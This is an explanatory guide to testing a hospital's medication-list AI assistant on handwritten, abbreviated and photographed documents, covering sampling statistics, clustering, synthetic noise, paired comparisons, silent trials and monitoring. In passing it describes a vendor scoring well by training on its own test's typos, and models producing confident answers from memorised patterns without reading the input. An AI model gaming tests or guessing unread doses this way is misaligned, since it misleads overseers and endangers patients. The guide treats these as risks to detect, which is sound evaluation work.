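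## How to evaluate reliability on messy inputs

The hospital receives documents with bad handwriting, shorthand and missing doses every day, so testing the medication-list assistant on messy inputs doesn't require inventing attacks. The main work is to collect a representative sample and establish the correct reading of each document.

### Choosing the documents

The hospital should test consecutive documents, meaning every letter, staff note and patient message that arrives in a set period. Someone who picks documents by hand may leave out the ones they can't read. The sample also has to include documents the software rejects. A test that used only accepted photographs would have missed most of the handwritten entries that Jayaraman's phone reader lost.

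A consecutive sample contains few documents of the rarer types. Suppose 10% of the hospital's letters are handwritten and 2% are phone photographs. A sample of 300 would include about 30 handwritten letters and six photographs. If the assistant makes no serious error on any of the 300, the true error rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of $p$ and independent errors, the chance of $n$ letters without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval:

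$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who read of an operation with no complications so far. For 300 letters the limit is 1%. For the 30 handwritten letters it is about 10%, and for the six photographs, where the shortcut is too rough, the exact figure is 39%. A vendor could truthfully report no errors in 300 letters even if the assistant gets one handwritten letter in ten wrong. (The formula used earlier for failed attacks is slightly more cautious and gives 1.3% for 300.)

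The hospital can keep collecting handwritten letters and photographs after it has enough typed ones, to learn more about the rarer types. It then has to weight each type's error rate by that type's real share of the letters. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Type of letter | Share of all letters | Letters tested | Letters with a serious error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 88% | 300 | 3 | 1% |
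| Handwritten | 10% | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| Photographed | 2% | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The assistant made serious errors on 42 of the 700 letters, or 6%, but the hospital would see a much lower rate in practice:

$$0.88 \times 1\% + 0.10 \times 8\% + 0.02 \times 15\% \approx 2\%$$

With 50,000 letters a year, about 1,000 would contain a serious error. Handwritten letters would account for 400 of these, although they make up only a tenth of all letters.

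### Many letters from one author

These calculations assume that each letter is independent evidence. Thirty letters from one family doctor are not independent, because they share handwriting, habits and abbreviations. If the assistant can read that doctor's zeros in one letter, it can probably read them in all 30, so the hospital will have learned little about whether it can read other doctors' zeros.

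Medical researchers have the same problem when they study many patients from one clinic. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the average number of letters per author, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for letters by the same author. $\rho$ is 0 if results for one author's letters are no more alike than results for letters by different authors, and 1 if all of an author's letters give the same result. Dividing the number of letters by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent letters. The table assumes 300 letters, no errors and a $\rho$ of 0.3.

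| Authors | Letters each | Worth this many independent letters | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 30 | 10 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 30 | 31 | 9.7% |

A test without errors gives no information about $\rho$, because every letter has the same result. The hospital has to assume a value or estimate it from an earlier test that had some failures. It is easier to take only a few letters from each author, and to also treat several medicines in one letter as a group.

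Evaluations of language models often ignore such grouping. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, so the questions provided only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

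### Establishing the correct answers

Two clinicians should independently write down the correct medication list for each document without seeing the assistant's draft, which could influence how they read a doubtful digit. They should have access to exactly the same information as the assistant, including last year's record if it can look that up. A third clinician can settle disagreements.

They also have to mark whether each item is recoverable, and they need a label for writing that is present but unreadable, which Somil and colleagues didn't have. Someone can phone the letter's author to find out what an unreadable dose was and so learn how much harm a guess would have done, but the correct response from the assistant is still to ask about the dose.

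The two clinicians can agree and still be wrong, because both may see the same plausible drug name in a scrawl. The hospital should therefore check a random sample of handwritten items with whoever wrote them, even when both clinicians were confident of the reading.

Other clinicians should then read the same documents in roughly the time they would have in a clinic, and they should be allowed to answer "unsure". They can't be the people who set the correct answers, since those people would score almost perfectly by definition. If pharmacists misread 2% of handwritten doses and the assistant misreads 8%, the assistant makes the process more dangerous unless later checks catch the extra errors. If both misread 8%, the hospital would gain more from switching to typed letters than from using a better model.

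### Real and artificial mess

Software can create messy test notes by damaging clean ones whose correct answers are already known. This avoids the problems of real notes, which contain private information and require clinicians to work out the correct answers. *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025), for example, tests medical image-and-text models by inserting, deleting, swapping or replacing random letters in the questions and adding unrelated sentences. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) makes its errors more realistic by basing them on each language's keyboard layout.

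In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026), Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues at NHS England used GPT-4o to write 20 to 50 hospital notes for each of 70 invented patients. Each invented staff member has a consistent writing style, such as bullet points or very short notes, and a random rate of typing errors, so style and errors are grouped by author, as they are in real notes.

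The team first added abbreviations by finding and replacing phrases from a clinician's list. But some abbreviations have meanings too complex for simple replacement, and clinicians who reviewed the notes found some of the results unrealistic. An LLM now adds the abbreviations to fit the sentence. It will mostly use abbreviations it can interpret, and the model under test can probably interpret them too, so the notes are a weak test of local shorthand such as "n3".

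Other features of the notes would affect a test of the medication assistant. GPT-4o at first gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy, so an assistant that always wrote "penicillin allergy" would have done well. Poulett and colleagues fixed this by choosing allergies at random according to how common they are nationally. They also use a model to check that each note includes every vital detail of the event it describes, and to rewrite the note if it doesn't. This makes the notes more consistent, but it removes the omissions that do so much harm in real notes. The team acknowledges that its notes lack some of the complexity of real records and may mostly reflect average cases.

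Having a model rewrite real notes carries a different risk, because the model can change clinical details. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (Liu, Soni and Nguyen, 2026) examined rewritten notes from the MIMIC databases, on the scale of a million notes. The rewritten notes kept the main clinical information but lost fine detail. Most often, the models misinterpreted clinical context, and they also confused times and measurements. If a rewrite changes 50 mg to 500 mg, an assistant that correctly copies the new dose would fail a test scored against the original note.

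The classic evidence that artificial errors are a poor substitute for natural ones comes from machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained small translation models on clean or damaged text, then tested them on several kinds of damage. They took the natural errors from collections of real mistakes, such as corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. The table gives French-to-English BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation (higher is better).

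| Trained on | Clean text | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled letters, typos and natural errors | 37.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on keyboard typos almost eliminated the damage from such typos but didn't help with natural errors. To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural errors in German. A third were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third were omitted letters. The artificial errors included neither kind. The table probably exaggerates the benefit of training on natural errors, because some of the same misspellings appeared in both the training and test sets.

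Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) showed in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that a better mixture of artificial errors can help. They randomly deleted, inserted, replaced and swapped letters in the training text. When they then tested on text with as many natural errors as they could add, the training recovered between about 20% of the lost BLEU score for Czech and 50% for German. Deletions helped most, which fits the missing letters in the German sample. But the training made almost no difference on Reddit posts, where the unusual text is less often misspellings than new words, slang and shortened forms, such as "catho" for "catholique". Clinical shorthand resembles these shortened forms more than it resembles typos.

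Current LLMs have seen far more natural misspellings in training than these models had, so the size of the gap won't carry over to them. The risk remains that a vendor can train an assistant on the kind of typo its own test generates, score well, and learn nothing about how the assistant handles a tired doctor's notes. Artificial notes are useful for checking that the software runs, comparing the effects of different defects, and testing rare cases that the hospital might wait years to see. The hospital still has to measure the error rate on real documents.

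### Comparing each note with a clean copy

The assistant may make an error on a messy letter that it would also make on a clean one, for example because it doesn't know the drug. To find out which errors the mess causes, the hospital can have a clean copy of each letter typed and run both versions through the assistant. The numbers below are invented results for 300 handwritten letters.

| | Messy version right | Messy version wrong |
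|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 240 | 36 |
| Clean version wrong | 6 | 18 |

The assistant gets 92% of the clean copies right and 82% of the originals, so the mess lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. A better scanner or typed letters might prevent many of the 36 errors that occur only on the messy version, but they wouldn't help with the 18 letters that the assistant gets wrong in both versions.

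Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because a letter that is difficult for other reasons affects both versions and largely cancels out. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference between two models, and the same formula works for two versions of a letter:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(\text{clean}) + \text{Var}(\text{messy}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\text{clean},\text{messy})}{n}}$$

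The covariance is larger when the assistant more often gets both versions of a letter right or both wrong. Here the standard error is 2.1 points, so the true loss is probably between 6 and 14 points. If the hospital instead compared 300 messy letters with 300 unrelated clean ones, the covariance would be zero and the range would be 5 to 15 points. The unpaired test would need about 510 letters of each kind to match the precision of the paired test.

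Even with pairing, a very small sample gives an imprecise estimate. When Jayaraman replaced the phone reader's language model with a larger one, the reader found three of the 45 handwritten entries instead of one. The 95% interval for the improvement ran from minus 5 to plus 17 percentage points, so the new model could have been slightly worse or much better.

If the original was a scan, the hospital should print and scan the clean copy too. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of handwriting with the effect of giving the model an image instead of text. A third version, an exact typed copy that keeps the author's abbreviations and spelling mistakes, can separate the effect of handwriting from the effect of shorthand. If the assistant misreads "MS" in the original and in this copy, but not in the fully corrected one, the abbreviation caused the error, not the handwriting.

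The person who types the clean copy mustn't add anything that a reader couldn't work out from the letter. If the dose has no unit and the context doesn't make the unit clear, the clean copy has no unit either. This method therefore can't measure the effect of missing facts. To measure that, the hospital needs letters where another source, such as a pharmacy record, shows what the author left out.

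### The measurements

The hospital should report several numbers, because each can look good while another is bad.

| Measurement | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by input type | Correct items divided by all items, separately for typing, handwriting, photographs and so on | Failure on a rare type that the overall average hides |
| Loss against the clean version | Accuracy on clean copies minus accuracy on originals | How much better input would help |
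| Flip rate | Share of letters where the clean and messy versions lead to different answers | Changes that cancel out in the average |
| Severity-weighted error | Average harm per item, with a larger weight for more dangerous errors | Whether the errors are misspelled names or tenfold doses |
| Correct abstention | Share of unrecoverable items the assistant asks about, and share of recoverable items it asks about needlessly | Guessing, or too many questions |
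| Variation | Differences between repeated runs, hospital sites and patient groups | Good results that depend on luck or on who wrote the letter |

Weighting errors by severity can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose that in 1,000 entries, assistant X misspells 30 brand names and assistant Y gets 10 doses dangerously wrong. Y is more accurate, at 99% compared with 97%. But if a wrong dose counts as 1 and a misspelled name as 0.01, X's total harm is 0.3 and Y's is 10.

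Evaluating abstention requires two rates: how often the assistant questions unrecoverable items, and how often it asks needless questions. Either rate alone could give a perfect score to an assistant that would not be useful in a clinic, since one that asks about everything would question every unrecoverable item and one that never asks would raise no needless questions.

As in the MIT study of treatment advice, the flip rate needs a baseline. The hospital should run the clean copy twice, measure the share of answers that change between those runs, and subtract it from the flip rate. According to *evalci* (2026), a model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models.

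Repeated runs also make the estimates more precise. If the assistant processes each of $n$ letters $K$ times, Miller's formula for the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \overline{\sigma^2}/K}{n}$$

where $x$ is the assistant's average accuracy on a letter and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average variation between runs on the same letter. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where letters would range evenly from impossible to easy, four runs halve the variance, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Four runs per letter are still good value, because a run costs little and a new letter needs two clinicians. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found a similar benefit on 164 programming problems. Averaging over repeated answers reduced the standard error of a paired comparison from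 about four points to one or two.

Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to remove this variation. Doing so changes how the model behaves, and can make it appear to read a letter perfectly when it would otherwise read it correctly 60% of the time. The test should use the same settings as the clinic.

Results from one site may not apply to another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) notes that documentation practices, local policies and language differ between healthcare settings. Vendors often have little evidence on this. Xian and colleagues found that, of more than 50 biomedical models, 31% had no robustness tests and only about 10% had been tested on data from outside sites. One third had consistent results across several datasets, which is weak evidence because it is usually unclear how the datasets are related. The same sample-size limits apply to patient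 groups. If only 30 of the letters are translations and the system makes no errors on them, its error rate for patients who need an interpreter could still be 10%.

### What a high score can hide

A model can get the right answer without reading the input. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions that pair a short case with medical images. Clinicians picked out 175 questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image, and the team removed the images. In another test, they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. The table shows accuracy for three of the models.

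| Test | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 questions, with image | 66.3% | 67.4% | 46.3% |
| Same questions, no image | 37.7% | 37.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 questions, original image | 83.3% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| Same questions, replaced image | 51.7% | 47.5% | 41.7% |

Without the image, GPT-5 scored almost twice the 20% expected from random guessing, perhaps because it had seen some of the published questions in training. The answer options also gave it clues. Replacing all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions lowered its accuracy without the image to 20%.

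GPT-4o, the most cautious model tested, had the lowest score, 3.4%, mainly because it refused to answer when the image was missing. Refusing was the right response, but the scoring counted it as an error.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made many more mistakes with the replacement images. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to link particular images with particular answers. They also note that the new images may have been harder to interpret, which could explain part of the increase.

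The medication assistant could get doses right in a similar way. Suppose 70% of letters that mention atenolol give the dose as 50 mg. An assistant that ignored the handwriting and always wrote "50 mg" would be right 70% of the time. All the errors would affect patients on unusual doses, whose doctors may have had a particular reason for choosing them.

Staff can check whether the assistant fills in doses it can't read by covering the dose in copies of 100 letters and counting how often it still lists one. It should do so only if the dose appears elsewhere. They can also change a clear 50 mg to 25 mg, which is another normal dose, and see whether the assistant's medication list changes too. These altered letters help explain a score, but staff should leave them out of the error rate because they don't occur in ordinary care.

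### Silent trials

The next step is to run the assistant on live documents without letting it affect care. *STEP* (2026) describes silent trials, in which a fixed version of the system processes real cases as they arrive and clinicians can't see its output. It cites a review that found 75 such evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

During the trial, doctors would write their medication lists as usual, without seeing the assistant's drafts. Staff would compare the two and check the original letter wherever they differ. They should also check a random sample of the lists that agree, since a doctor and a model can make the same mistake, such as misreading a looped zero.

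A silent trial can reveal problems that stored letters don't, such as pages that arrive in the wrong order or a record that isn't available when the assistant needs it, but it can't show how doctors will use the drafts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool at the clinic operator Penda Health that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. Staff discovered that slow computer systems were delaying its advice only when they watched clinicians use it in live care. Penda also kept the tool running silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it, which showed when it would have warned them and gave the team a comparison group.

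*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends following the silent trial with a limited rollout that has stopping criteria set in advance. The hospital might start with one clinic and agree to switch the assistant off if two dangerous doses reach signed lists in a month. Without such a rule, staff who have put months into the project may explain away each error.

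### Monitoring after deployment

Doctors' edits to the assistant's drafts are the easiest evidence of its performance to collect, but they are hard to interpret. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) followed 4.5 months of live use of an LLM inside a health record and measured success by whether clinicians accepted each answer. Information about the user's context, such as specialty, helped predict acceptance. A drop in the acceptance rate may therefore reflect new staff rather than worse drafts. Doctors can also accept a wrong dose because they didn't notice it.

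The hospital therefore needs to keep comparing a random sample of drafts with the original documents. A small audit detects changes slowly. Suppose staff check 50 letters a week and the usual error rate is 2%, so they expect four errors in four weeks. If they investigate whenever they find eight or more, they will raise a false alarm in about 5% of four-week periods. But if the error rate doubles, they will miss the increase in the first four weeks nearly half the time. Checking more letters would help, as would adding extra handwritten ones and reweighting the results as before.

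Staff should also track the documents themselves. If the share of handwritten letters rises from 10% to 20%, replacing typed ones, the overall error rate in the earlier example goes from about 2.0% to 2.7%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. A new scanner, a new referral form or a group of new junior doctors could have a similar effect.

The assistant may change too, sometimes because its supplier replaces the underlying model. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), which tests a system that finds suitable trials for patients, treats any substantial change to the model, prompts or search software as a new version that needs local testing before clinical use. The hospital can keep its paired letters and run both the old and new versions of the assistant on them. It should replace some of the letters each year, because staff will gradually adjust the prompts to suit the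 letters they know.
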